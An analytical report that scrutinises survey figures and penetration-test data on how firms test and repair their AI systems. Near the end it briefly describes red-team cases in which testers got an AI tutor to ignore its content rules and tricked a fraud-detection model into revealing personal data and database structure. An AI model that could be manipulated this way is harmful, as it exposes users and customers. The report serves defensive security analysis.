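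HackerOne's stronger claim is that firms with wide coverage are 16% less likely to report an incident. The press release describes these firms as testing 91% or more of their systems, but the report's web page describes them as testing "most systems", the same words it uses for the 66%. The web page's description can't be right if "most" means 61% or more, because 81% is only about 9% lower than 89%, so the claim must concern firms that test nearly everything.

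Incidents are common even in that group. HackerOne's percentages imply a rate between 71% and 79%, depending on the group's size. If the group is a third of the sample, the difference from other firms is larger than chance would normally produce. If it is only 33 firms, as Williams's 89% would imply, the rates are about 72% for the group and 86% for other firms, and the 14-point difference is smaller than its 16-point margin of error. So either the press figure is wrong or HackerOne's claim is based on too few firms.

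Even if the difference is real, wide coverage may not be the cause, because it is easier to achieve with few systems. To reach 91%, a firm with ten AI systems has to test all ten, while a firm with two only has to test both. The wide-coverage group therefore probably includes many firms with little AI, which have fewer systems to attack. In HackerOne's results, organisations with eight to ten AI systems reported 82% more types of attack than those with two.

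A firm's maturity with AI could also affect how many incidents it has. HackerOne's *AI Security Testing Is the Maturity Milestone for Modern Organizations* describes early adopters as running pilots and internal tools, while more mature users offer AI to outsiders and connect it to core software. An early adopter could have few incidents because few outsiders can reach its systems. A firm with a well-run security department probably tests widely and also limits what its assistants can do, and those limits may prevent more incidents than the testing.

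HackerOne's 16% figure may understate the benefit of wide coverage, because the survey question covers vulnerabilities as well as attacks. A firm that finds a flaw in its own chatbot before any criminal does could still answer yes. Firms that test everything have more chances to find such flaws, while firms that test little may have flaws they don't know about. A question about attacks that caused damage would avoid most of this problem.

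### The cost of repairs

According to HackerOne, firms in the gap have 70% higher annual repair costs than those that test nearly all their AI systems. This comparison leaves out the firms in between, which would have shown whether costs fall steadily as coverage rises. It also leaves out the cost of testing, so it can't show that wide testing saves money overall.

The figure appears to be a firm's total cost, which depends on how much AI the firm runs. HackerOne found that organisations with eight to ten systems had 2.4 times the attack costs of those with two. Suppose repair costs follow the same pattern and testing doesn't affect them. If two-thirds of the firms in the gap had eight to ten systems, but only a tenth of the firms that test nearly everything did, the firms in the gap would pay 70% more for repairs. That split is very uneven, so the number of systems probably explains only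 part of the difference. HackerOne could check by comparing firms with the same number of systems.

Firms with eight to ten AI systems have four or five times as many as firms with two, but only 2.4 times the cost, so their cost per system is 40% to 52% lower. This is evidence against HackerOne's view that the higher cost shows risk "compounds" as firms add AI. HackerOne also describes organisations "expanding" from two systems to eight or more, although a survey taken once most likely compares different firms.

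### Finding more by testing more

Alongside the survey, HackerOne publishes counts of the flaws that researchers report through its platform. These counts are more reliable than opinions because they record work done, but they rise when more people look for flaws. SecurityBrief US reported that customer programmes involving AI had grown by 270% and AI vulnerability reports by 210%. If both figures cover the same year, there were 3.7 times as many programmes and 3.1 times as many reports, or about 16% fewer reports per programme. Valid reports of prompt injection, however, rose by 540%, or about 73% per programme.

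The growth in reports may also have slowed sharply. In its later annual report, HackerOne (2026) said that valid AI vulnerability reports had risen 222% over two years. If the 210% rise covers the first of those years and HackerOne counted the same way both times, reports rose only about 4% in the second year. Williams's statement that reports have "more than tripled" since 2024 would then be true, but nearly all of the increase would have come in the first year.

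Some firms might not want wider coverage yet because their backlog of unfixed flaws is growing. According to the same annual report, open valid reports of all kinds grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, although firms were fixing critical flaws faster. In a separate survey of 111 security leaders, 70% said confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could fix them.

### HiddenLayer's survey

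HiddenLayer, which sells software for protecting AI systems, published its own survey six days after HackerOne. HiddenLayer (2026) reports a sample of 250 IT and security leaders, while HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the same report, credits "500+ security professionals". The larger number may include people who contributed in some other way. The page describes adversarial testing only as still "uneven" and gives no percentage.

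In a HiddenLayer survey two years earlier, only 14% of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on AI models, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*. That figure is not directly comparable with HackerOne's 66%, because a formal test need not involve an attack and the two companies also seem to have counted different things. HiddenLayer's respondents had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, so testing 61% of them would mean testing more than 1,000, whereas HackerOne's example of a larger user has eight to ten systems.

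The two surveys' incident figures also differ. HiddenLayer found that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, so at most 69% could have reported one, well below HackerOne's 84%. Much of the gap is probably because HackerOne also counted vulnerabilities. HiddenLayer also found that 53% of respondents admitted withholding breach reports for fear of a backlash, so there is reason to distrust low incident figures in any survey.

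HiddenLayer's commercial interest is as clear as HackerOne's. It sells continuous automated attack simulation, and HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million of new investment in September. *The Most Comprehensive AI Security Platform*, a HiddenLayer sales page, lists survey results under the heading "Proven Impact at Enterprise Scale", although they describe the market's problems and not what the product achieved. It reports that 71% of respondents say attacks on AI have "increased or remained the same", which combines two answers, so most of those people could have seen no increase.

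HiddenLayer reports that 91% of organisations added AI security budgets for 2025, but more than 40% gave AI security less than 10% of their budget. HiddenLayer treats this as underinvestment, though whether it is depends on how much of a firm's business runs on AI. The figure, like Cobalt's, doesn't separate human testers from software.

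## The World Economic Forum survey and others from outside the testing trade

Cobalt and HackerOne both profit when firms decide they need more tests, so surveys by organisations with a different main business are a useful check. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of respondents whose organisations had a process for assessing AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, which supports the idea that AI security checks have spread. But such a process need not include attacking the tool. A smaller dataset on security chiefs did cover testing, and 71% of them had not tested their AI systems at all.

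### The rise from 37% to 64%

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, publishes a yearly cyber security report with the consultancy Accenture. Neither mainly sells pentests, but Accenture sells security services, and the Forum's members include many large technology companies. Both benefit when executives pay attention to cyber risk. They have less to gain from reporting that firms have improved, which is a reason to take the rise seriously.

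The Forum asked respondents whether their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. It used the same wording in both years, but the sample and the published answers differed. The first column below comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) and the second from its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

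| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 2 September to 11 October 2024 | 25 August to 1 October 2025 |
| Responses received | 409, from 57 countries | 873, from 99 countries |
| Respondents who qualified | 321 | 804, from 92 countries |
| Answers published | Yes, no | Yes (periodically), yes (once), no, don't know |
| Organisations with a process | 37% | 64% |

The 64% consists of 40% who said their organisation reviewed AI tools periodically and 24% who said it reviewed them once. Another 29% had no process and 7% didn't know. The Forum combines these last two groups when it writes that roughly a third of organisations have no process, so the true share could be from 29% to 36%.

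The Forum also calls the 40% a sign of progress towards continuous checking, which is harder to support. The 2025 edition doesn't separate periodic reviews from one-time reviews. Since only 37% had any process that year, the share with periodic reviews must have risen by at least 3 points, but a rise that small could be due to chance. "Periodically" is also an odd answer to a question about what happens before deployment. Some respondents may have meant that they reassess tools already in use, and others that a committee meets every quarter to approve new ones.

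### Could different respondents explain the rise?

A 27-point rise is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error would be about 6 points if both samples were random. The rise may instead reflect a change in who answered, since the second sample was two and a half times as large as the first.

The 2025 results by size help to test this. Among small organisations, 31% had a process, compared with 46% of medium-sized ones and 59% of large ones. The overall rate was 37%, so between about 60% and 79% of respondents must have worked for small organisations. If the next sample had contained equal numbers of each size and nothing else had changed, the overall rate would have been about 45%, which accounts for 8 points of the 27-point increase. Even a sample made up entirely of large organisations would have reached only 59%.

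A shift towards better-defended organisations is not enough to explain the increase either. In 2026, 83% of organisations that rated their own cyber resilience as high had a process for assessing AI security, against 39% of those that rated it insufficient. Even the 39% is above the average for all organisations surveyed a year earlier.

Several changes together could still explain much of the rise. The World Economic Forum says the 2026 respondents included 316 chief information security officers. It also thanks outside bodies, including the Cloud Security Alliance, for contributing to the survey. If these bodies passed the questionnaire to their members, they may have drawn in respondents who take AI security more seriously than most.

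The new answer options may also have raised the figure. A respondent whose firm had once reviewed a chatbot might have said no to a yes-or-no question but chosen "once" when the survey offered it. If all 24% who chose "once" would have said no a year earlier, the rise would shrink to 3 points. That is unlikely, because a single review before deployment is a process in the ordinary sense. Most of the 27-point increase is probably real, though the true figure is probably lower. Cobalt's surveys also show a rise, from 66% to 77%, but their sample changed too.

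### How typical are these organisations?

Official British statistics suggest that the Forum's respondents are far more careful than ordinary businesses. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses. The department uses the results to make policy and promotes its own security schemes, but it does not sell security tests.

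The survey added two questions on AI this year, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Of these, 24% had practices or processes to manage the security risks, which is about 7% of all businesses.

The 24% includes firms that are only considering AI and have little reason to have a process yet, so the share among actual users is probably higher. Most of the gap between the 24% and the Forum's 64% probably comes from differences in firm size. DSIT reports that 97% of British businesses, excluding sole traders, have fewer than 50 employees. It criticises other surveys for concentrating on larger organisations with their own security staff.

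The two surveys' questions about suppliers are more closely comparable. In the Forum's survey, 66% of organisations assessed the security maturity of their suppliers. In the British survey, 15% of all businesses and 48% of large ones reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, with a margin of error of about 8 points for the large businesses. The questions differ a little, and the Forum's respondents come from all over the world, but their organisations seem more careful than the average large British company. The 64% is therefore best understood as a figure for organisations that already take part in discussions about cyber security.

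### Vetting a tool and attacking it

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that writes up doctors' notes. The hospital's security office sends the supplier forty questions, checks where the data will be stored, reads a certificate and approves the purchase. The hospital can now truthfully tell the Forum that it has a process for assessing AI tools, even though nobody has tried to make the assistant reveal one patient's notes to another patient.

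The Forum's other results suggest that many processes look like this one. When it asked CEOs which security issue with generative AI concerned them most, 30% chose data leaks, 28% chose attackers' growing abilities, and only 15% chose the technical security of the AI systems themselves. An executive worried about staff pasting confidential files into a chatbot will want to know what the supplier does with the data, and the supplier can answer much of that in a questionnaire.

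Checks on suppliers show a similar pattern. While 66% of organisations assessed their suppliers, only 27% simulated incidents or practised recovery with partners. The World Economic Forum concludes that firms often treat these checks as a "compliance checklist". The questions cover suppliers of all kinds, so the answers are indirect evidence about AI. But firms are probably not much more thorough with AI tools than with their other purchases.

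A check before deployment also misses AI that suppliers later add to existing software through updates, which the Forum points out is common. If an accounting program that a company approved in 2022 gains an AI assistant in 2026, the company may not think to repeat the review, because it isn't deploying anything new.

Surveys with stricter questions produce much lower figures. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) describes a survey of more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and Europe by SandboxAQ, which sells security software. It found that 79% of their organisations were using AI in production, but only 28% had done a full AI-specific security assessment. The survey appeared in July 2025, about a month before the Forum began collecting responses for its 64% figure.

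The most direct evidence on testing comes from IANS, a company that sells research and advice to chief information security officers (CISOs). In its data on 113 CISOs from the first half of 2026, 66% had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% had a policy but had done no testing.

At most 29% of this group had done any testing, while 77% of Cobalt's respondents reported regular assessments. The margin of error for 113 people is about 8 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference. But the groups probably differed. Almost all of Cobalt's respondents worked for firms that were adding AI to their own products, and those firms have more reason to test than firms that only buy AI tools. Cobalt also asked about "assessments", which could include a document review, while IANS presents its figure as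 evidence that adversarial testing is missing. IANS has a small sample and an interest in showing gaps that its advisers can help to close. Its result is still consistent with the Forum's if many organisations assess AI tools only by reviewing documents.

### What buyers ask of suppliers

A buyer can ask a tool's supplier for a recent pentest report instead of testing the tool, so that customers do not each pay for the same work. Cobalt's 2026 survey suggests that buyers often go without one. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, reports that 86% of organisations deploy vendor tools without proof of security testing, even though 75% ranked third-party software among their top risks.

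The 86% figure covers vendor tools in general, not only AI, and a firm could be included because of one unimportant program out of two hundred. The figure is compatible with the Forum's finding that 66% of organisations assess their suppliers, because an assessment can include a security questionnaire that doesn't require a test report. If both percentages applied to the same set of organisations, at least 52% would assess suppliers and still use some tools without proof that anyone had tested them.

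The figure for customer demand is less reliable. Bright Defense's account of Cobalt's survey says that 61% of customers now request third-party pentest reports, up 13 points from the year before. In Cobalt's own results, the share of respondents who wanted a "strategic pause" also rose 13 points to 61%. The match could be a coincidence, but a mix-up is more likely. If so, the share of customers who request these reports is unknown, and customer pressure becomes a weaker explanation for the growth in testing.

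The two figures would also be hard to reconcile if they described the same buyers. If 61% of buyers insisted on a report before using any tool, at most 39% could deploy tools without proof. Both figures could be true if buyers ask for reports but accept a refusal, or if they ask only about their most important software.

Security Magazine's *Report Finds AI Security Fails to Match AI Usage* covers an August 2026 study by Guardrail Technologies that used public disclosures rather than a questionnaire. The study compared how companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, document their use of AI and their security measures for it. The companies did not choose whether to take part, but they do choose what to disclose. A bank might red-team its AI systems every quarter and not mention it, since details could help an attacker. Another company's lawyers might copy the same paragraph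 on "rigorous testing" into its disclosures every year. A gap between disclosed AI use and disclosed security is therefore weak evidence about how much testing companies do.

### Who is in charge of securing AI

The AI Security Decisions Report, which the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu published in September 2026, is about who owns the problem. More than 300 security professionals completed their survey. Zeltser and Yu have released the questions and the data, so other people can check how answers to different questions overlap, which Cobalt's published results don't allow. They also use the results to promote their AI Defense Matrix, a grid for planning the protection of AI systems, and a catalogue of products to go with it. Their respondents were probably volunteers with an interest in the subject.

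*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) gives no figure for adversarial testing. The most closely related results concern controls, which are protective measures such as access limits or monitoring. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, controls they built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security.

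Dedicated controls were least common for the three things that make AI agents work:

- The orchestration layer connects the model to tools and data.
- Runtime data consists of the prompts, documents and memory that the agent works from.
- The agent's identity is the set of credentials it uses to gain access to other systems.

For a shop's refund assistant, these would be the software that lets it issue refunds, the messages and photographs it receives, and the account it uses to reach the payment system. Prompt injection enters through the runtime data, and the credentials largely determine how much damage it can do. Respondents seem to know this, since they named runtime data and agent identities most often as their biggest worry.

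An asset without a dedicated control still has some protection if an ordinary access system limits what the agent's account can do. Somebody has to check whether it does, and a pentest is a good way to do that. These results show where testers could start.

The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was responsible. Those in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser thinks many of these organisations haven't yet made a deliberate choice about securing AI. They may also have little AI to secure, which would explain why they lack both an owner and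 controls. The comparison is rough because the undecided group contains only about 40 people.

In Cobalt's survey, more respondents wanted stronger testing than planned more red-teaming, and unclear ownership could help explain the gap. Someone has to commission a red-team operation, accept the risk of disruption and make developers act on the results. If a firm's heads of security, data and engineering each think this is somebody else's job, they may all agree that testing is too weak without any of them budgeting for red-teaming, and more money alone would not solve that problem.

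### What security chiefs spend money on

*Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, offers the best evidence on budgets from outside the testing trade. BCG surveyed 302 respondents in March 2026 with GLG, a company that connects clients with paid experts. BCG advises executives on budget decisions, so it benefits if they find them difficult, but it has no particular reason to favour human testers over software.

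In this survey and one from May 2025, respondents reported or expected average yearly increases in security budgets of 7% to 12%. Asked how AI adoption would affect security spending over the next three to five years, 49% expected a rise for a year or two before growth returned to normal. Another 18% expected AI mostly to shift money between categories.

BCG asked about 27 named categories of spending, from firewalls to data encryption, and none of them is penetration testing or red-teaming. The closest may be vulnerability assessment and management, where 46% of respondents expected to spend more in 2026 than in 2025, 49% expected no change and 4% expected to spend less. A company could record a penetration test there, or under application security or managed services. Since BCG describes the categories as products, much of the money probably goes on software.

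Only 70 respondents answered BCG's question about AI controls. Their organisations used about two of the ten listed controls on average. Formal governance processes were the most common, at 41% (about 29 organisations), while 16% (about 11) had a system for detecting prompt injection. The difference fits the pattern of organisations adopting paperwork faster than technical measures, although detecting an attack in a live system is different from testing for the weakness beforehand. The list did not include attack testing of any kind, so an organisation with an excellent red team and no other measures would have appeared to have no controls.

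BCG also argues that organisations with many AI controls suffer less from AI threats. It compares 18 respondents who had at least seven active controls with 26 who had three or fewer. Across three types of threat, between 18% and 29% of the first group reported a significant impact, against 30% to 46% of the second. With so few respondents, the margin of error on each difference is at least 25 points, so chance could produce gaps of about this size. The comparison gives a security chief little support for hiring testers, because it doesn't measure testing or reliably show that the listed controls work.

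## What Cobalt's penetration tests of AI products found and how much was fixed

In Cobalt's 2026 analysis of its penetration test records, testers rated 32% of their findings in AI products as high-risk, compared with 12% of findings across all its tests. Customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings by the time of the analysis, up from 21% in the previous edition. If firms struggle to fix the flaws they already know about, hiring more human testers may not be the best use of extra money.

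### Whose products, and how many tests

The 2026 records cover more than 16,500 pentests over five years, at more than 2,700 organisations according to Cobalt's press release. Cobalt removed details that could identify customers and gave the data to the Cyentia Institute to analyse. Using an outside analyst gives Cobalt less room to choose calculations that favour it, but its own testers still decided what to report and how serious each flaw was.

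Cobalt's records cover only its paying customers, so they don't represent all firms with AI products. They leave out start-ups with no security budget and companies that do all their testing in-house. Cobalt reported that its customer growth in 2025 was particularly strong among medium-sized and large companies. Customers also choose which products to test, and they probably choose ones that handle sensitive data or that a client has asked about.

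This could bias the results in either direction. Firms that pay for pentests may build more carefully than others, in which case the average AI product is less secure than those Cobalt tested. If they mostly submit their riskiest products, the average is more secure. The repair rate is more likely to be too high than too low, because firms that pay to learn about their flaws probably care more than most about fixing them.

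The number of AI tests is much smaller than 16,500. Cobalt's 2025 report describes them only as "a specific subset" of its pentests, but the published percentages give some indication of scale. A chart of the most common findings in 2024 lists seven types of flaw, and the smallest total that fits all seven percentages is 165 findings. For the equivalent 2026 figures, the smallest total is 402. Larger totals would also fit, but 402 is probably close to the actual number, because several of the percentages match simple fractions such as 7 out of 25 and 6 out of 16.

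If a typical test produced five findings, 402 findings would come from about 80 tests, or roughly 0.5% of the total. About 129 of them would be high-risk, and customers would have fixed about 50 of those. With this many findings, chance can't explain the difference between 32% and 12%, but a few large customers could noticeably change the repair rate.

### How serious the findings were

The 32% is a share of findings, so it does not show that AI products have more high-risk flaws than other software. Suppose testers find six flaws in a chatbot, two of them high-risk, and 25 in an online shop, three of them high-risk. The shop has more high-risk flaws, even though the chatbot has the higher share (33% against 12%). Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) describes high-risk findings in language-model applications as "surfacing at 2.7x the rate of traditional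 software", which is easy to misread as 2.7 times as many per product.

The overall share was 13% in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), which put the ratio at about 2.5, so it has not held at 2.7 for two years as Cobalt states. The AI share did stay at 32%, and Cobalt treats this stability as proof that the high share is more than a first-year effect. But Cobalt began testing language models in 2022, so a five-year dataset should include the AI tests from the earlier edition. If the 2026 figure pools all five years, some of the stability comes from counting the same findings twice.

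Cobalt breaks down the 2026 findings by type. The last column shows the counts that fit a total of 402.

| Type of flaw | Share of AI findings | Share of these rated high-risk | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 52 of 151 |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 10 of 41 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.2% | 28% | 7 of 25 |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 6 of 16 |
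| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 1 of 2 |

Cobalt calls the flaws in the last row rare but "catastrophic when they land". That may be reasonable for model theft, but the 50% figure could come from a single serious finding.

Prompt injection made up a much smaller share of findings in the 2024 chart, at 11.5%. SQL injection, an old type of database flaw, came first at 19.4%. Customers may since have started building products that are more exposed to prompt injection, testers may have become better at finding it, or Cobalt may have changed how it classifies flaws. The two editions cover rather different mixes of flaws, which makes it harder to compare how quickly customers fixed them.

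### How much customers had fixed

Cobalt writes that for every serious AI flaw customers fix, two remain open. With a resolution rate of 38.4%, the number is closer to 1.6 (61.6 ÷ 38.4). The previous edition's rate of 21% gives about 3.8, so customers had made considerable progress.

The AI rate was still the lowest for any type of test. Customers fixed 77.3% of the equivalent findings in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Cobalt also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. That figure is a less suitable comparison because the 38% for AI appears to pool all customers' findings, so a few customers with many unfixed flaws can lower it.

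AI findings are also likely to be newer on average than other findings, so customers have had less time to fix them, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose customers eventually fixed 77% of AI flaws too, and made half of those repairs within 36 days, the latest repair time Cobalt reports. The rate at the time of analysis would then be as low as 38% only if the typical finding was about five weeks old, which is hard to believe for tests that go back to 2022.

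The resolution rate counts only completed repairs, so an unfixed finding may be less dangerous than Cobalt's description of flaws "rotting in production" suggests. The customer may have withdrawn the product, cut off its access to important data, or decided that the risk was acceptable.

### Slower repairs or harder ones?

The time customers took to fix high-risk AI findings rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt argues that this happened because teams became more ambitious, fixing only easy flaws in 2025 and then moving on to harder ones.

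| | Year 1 | Year 2, if harder flaws are the cause | Year 2, if repairs have slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws fixed | 21, in 19 days each | 21, in 19 days each | 38, in 36 days each |
| Hard flaws fixed | 0 | 17, in 57 days each | 0 |
| Total fixed | 21 | 38 | 38 |
| Average repair time | 19 days | 36 days | 36 days |

In the middle column, the firm fixes easy flaws as quickly as before and has started fixing hard ones, so the average is (21 × 19 + 17 × 57) ÷ 38 = 36 days. In the last column, the firm takes almost twice as long to do the same kind of work. Both versions of year 2 match Cobalt's published figures.

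The example uses a mean, but it is unclear whether Cobalt's figures are means or medians. The 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean, as does Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*. A year later, Cobalt called both the 19 and the 36 days medians, while Infosecurity Magazine reported them as means. The difference can be large. If five repairs take 5, 10, 19, 40 and 300 days, the median is 19 days and the mean is about 75. The Cyentia Institute gives medians for its other repair times, so the 19 and 36 days are probably medians too.

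With a median, Cobalt's explanation can still work, but only if the earlier repair times were more spread out than in the table and nearly all the additional repairs were slow. The table's middle column would have a median of 19 days, because 21 of the 38 repairs still take 19 days. Harder repairs could raise the median to 36 if, for example, 11 of the original 21 repairs took up to 19 days, eight took between 20 and 36, and two took longer. If all 17 new repairs then took more than 36 days, half of the 38 would be finished by day 36.

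The increase could have other causes. A repair counts toward the average only once it is finished, so slow repairs are added late. If a tester reported a flaw in January 2025 and the customer fixed it that September, the flaw would count as open in the first edition and as a repair of about eight months in the second. The average can therefore rise as a dataset gets older, even if nobody changes how they work.

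A change in customers could have a similar effect. According to the Cyentia Institute, organisations with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix serious findings of all kinds, while those with 100 or fewer took 27 days. If AI testing spread from small software firms to large companies, the average repair time would rise even if no firm slowed down.

The increase in fix time overstates any slowdown. If the figures are medians, customers had fixed about 19% of all high-risk AI findings within 36 days in the 2026 data (half of the 38.4% fixed overall), compared with between 10.5% and 21% in the 2025 data. The share fixed within 36 days therefore fell by at most about 2 percentage points and may have risen by almost 9. The 36-day figure is also close to the 39 days that the median organisation takes to fix high-risk findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt.

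Cobalt could check whether repairs slowed by comparing the same type of flaw across years at firms of similar size. It would take the high-risk prompt injections that testers reported in 2024 and in 2025, and count how many from each year customers had fixed within 19, 36 and 90 days of the report. If customers fixed simple flaws as quickly as before and fixed more of the hard ones, Cobalt's explanation would be right. If simple flaws took longer to fix, repairs would have slowed.

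Such a comparison has to include flaws that are still open. Cobalt already does this with its half-life measure, the number of days it takes to fix half of all findings, including those still open in the total. For high-risk findings, the half-life was 10 days in the fastest tenth of organisations and 249 days in the slowest tenth. A half-life for AI findings alone, by year and type of flaw, would be more informative than the change from 19 to 36.

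### Why serious AI flaws stay open

Developers have a standard fix for SQL injection but not for prompt injection. The *Cybersecurity Snapshot* from Tenable, which sells software for managing security flaws, therefore recommends ongoing risk management instead of a simple patch.

Most firms also build on a model that another company trained. If the fault lies in the model, the firm can report it and wait for a fix, but the supplier may have other priorities. Otherwise, the firm has to redesign the product around the fault, which can mean changing what data the model receives, what it can do and who approves its actions. The redesign needs a budget and development time, and it competes with new features for both.

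Two anonymised cases in Cobalt's 2025 report show how different these repairs can be. In one, pentesters wrote prompts that made an education company's AI tutor ignore its content rules and discuss human reproduction, a topic unsuitable for its students. They recommended stricter input checks, output filters and better instructions for the model. These measures make the problem rarer, but a determined student may still find a wording that works, so it is hard to say when the company could call the finding fixed.

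In the other case, a financial technology company gave a language model access to transactions and customer information to help detect fraud. Pentesters tricked the model into revealing personal data and the structure of the company's database. The recommended fix included giving the model access only to the data it needed, which the company could do without its model supplier. An attacker might still manipulate the model, but would get much less data from it.

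The fraud-detection case shows that a fault in the model can sometimes be repaired, so suppliers probably do not fully explain the low resolution rate. The 2024 chart is further evidence of this. If it was based on 165 findings, 32 of them were SQL injection, a flaw that testers usually rate as serious. At Cobalt's rates, about 53 of the 165 would be high-risk, and customers would have fixed about 11 of those. Even if all 11 repairs were for SQL injection, most of the SQL injection flaws would have stayed open, even though the remedy is well known.

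This estimate is rough, because the 32% and 21% cover a longer period than the chart, and Cobalt's testers may have rated some of the SQL injections as minor. Some of these flaws could also be harder to fix than usual because the language model writes the database query. Still, the estimate suggests that ordinary organisational problems matter too. Cobalt mentions several, such as security teams that join a project just before launch, a lack of staff who understand language models, and managers who accept a risk to release a product sooner.

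Firms could try to block attacks on flaws they can't repair, but they risk blocking customers too. A survey described by the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 17% of organisations set their web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, to block attacks automatically. Many feared disrupting legitimate business. A chatbot filter poses a similar problem, since a customer's unusual but harmless request can look like an attack.

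### Should extra money go on repairs?

The low resolution rate supports an argument for spending extra money on developers and safer designs before buying more tests. Suppose a firm's AI products contain 200 high-risk flaws, of which its testers find 100 and its developers fix 38. If the firm doubles its testing and finds all 200 but still fixes only 38%, it fixes 76. If it keeps testing at the same level but fixes 77% of the flaws it finds, the rate for APIs, it fixes 77.

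The two results are almost equal, but doubling the tests achieves this only if developers also do twice as much repair work. If they have no spare time, the extra tests only lengthen the list of unfixed flaws. Leaders may not see this problem, since far more leaders than practitioners told Cobalt that their organisation met its repair deadlines.

AI tools are likely to add to the backlog. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training company SANS, describes pentests in which an AI agent searches the source code under human supervision. Testers now commonly find five critical flaws on the first day of these pentests, in systems that a skilled person had tested a year earlier. Sprague (2026), in *AI floods security teams with findings*, concludes that the advantage comes from what teams do with the findings.

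AI may eventually relieve the shortage of people to make repairs, but it was not reliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complex flaws in ordinary software. Few of the repairs fully succeeded, and the models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or changed how the program behaved. Stronger models have appeared since, and the flaws were not in AI products, but the experiment suggests that a firm using AI to write repairs should have an engineer check them.

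Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 900 security leaders, in which over 80% of the organisations that did not patch within a day had had incidents involving already known flaws. This is only weak evidence that faster repairs prevent attacks, because organisations that do patch within a day may have many such incidents too.

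The best evidence for the repair argument comes from Cobalt's own records. According to Cobalt, fast and slow organisations start with about the same share of high-risk findings and diverge only after they receive the pentest report. The difference therefore lies in how they handle the results. But all of these organisations had already paid for a test, so the comparison is weak evidence about those that have never had one.

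Cobalt replies that tests help firms decide which risks to fix and which to accept. In the example above, doubling the tests leaves 124 flaws and improving repairs leaves 123. The firm that doubled its tests knows about all 124, so it can fix the worst ones first and keep sensitive data away from the rest. The firm that improved its repairs knows about only 23 of its remaining flaws, and an attacker may find the other 100.

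The two anonymised cases support this reply. Both would be listed as prompt injection, but one produced an unsuitable lesson, while the other, in a fraud-detection tool, exposed personal data and part of the database's structure. A company with both problems and one free developer should fix the fraud-detection tool first. A pentest makes that priority clear by showing what an attacker can obtain, although a cheaper design review might also have revealed that the model had access to too much data.

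The value of another test therefore depends on what a firm already knows. A firm that has never tested its AI assistant will probably learn enough from a first pentest to justify the price. A firm with dozens of serious findings still unfixed would usually do better to hire developers, redesign the product and pay for a short retest of the fixes. A full red-team operation would make more sense after that, since the team might otherwise get in through a flaw the firm had known about for months.

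## Human testers compared with automated ones

Trials give only mixed support to the claim that people find flaws that machines miss. Against language models, automated attackers have succeeded more often than people when someone else chose the targets and goals. On ordinary computer networks, the best AI agents have found as many flaws as good professionals but missed some serious ones. In a 2026 controlled trial, people with an AI assistant found nearly three times as many flaws as people without one, but strayed outside the permitted targets far more often. A firm short of human testers may therefore mainly need people who can direct and check AI tools.

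### What buyers say they want

The results of Synack's 2026 survey are compatible with Cobalt's, although they seem to conflict. In Synack's survey, 64% preferred testing led by AI agents with human oversight, and 87% were planning, piloting or already using AI agents for pentests. In Cobalt's, only 9% supported fully automated testing. An agent with human oversight is not fully automated, so someone who wants software to run most attacks and a pentester to handle the critical systems could have chosen both Synack's answer and the hybrid that 47% of Cobalt's respondents preferred.

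The surveys differ on who leads the work, and each result suits the company that published it. Synack sells pentests that combine AI agents with a network of human researchers. Cobalt mainly sells pentests by people, although it launched an autonomous product in July 2026.

Synack's other figures are imprecise. The 87% counts a firm that plans to try an agent next year the same as one that runs agents every night. The survey also found that 95% expected agents to displace traditional testing services to some extent, which could mean anything from one cancelled contract to full replacement. The most useful figure may be that organisations test only 32% of their attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to reach. Testing all of it equally well would take about three times as much work. Few organisations could hire enough testers for that, so this is a better argument for automation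 than the respondents' preferences are.

In the Omdia survey that Cobalt sponsored in May 2026, 94% of respondents considered it important to keep humans in the loop, and 60% expected analysts to move from carrying out attacks to supervising autonomous ones. At least 54% must have given both answers, so for most respondents a "human in the loop" could be someone who supervises attacks instead of carrying them out. This fits badly with Cobalt's case for more human-led red-team operations.

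In the same survey, 88% of respondents expected to spend more on offensive security over the next year, including 23% who planned significant increases. These figures, like Cobalt's own budget figures, don't separate spending on human testers from spending on software.

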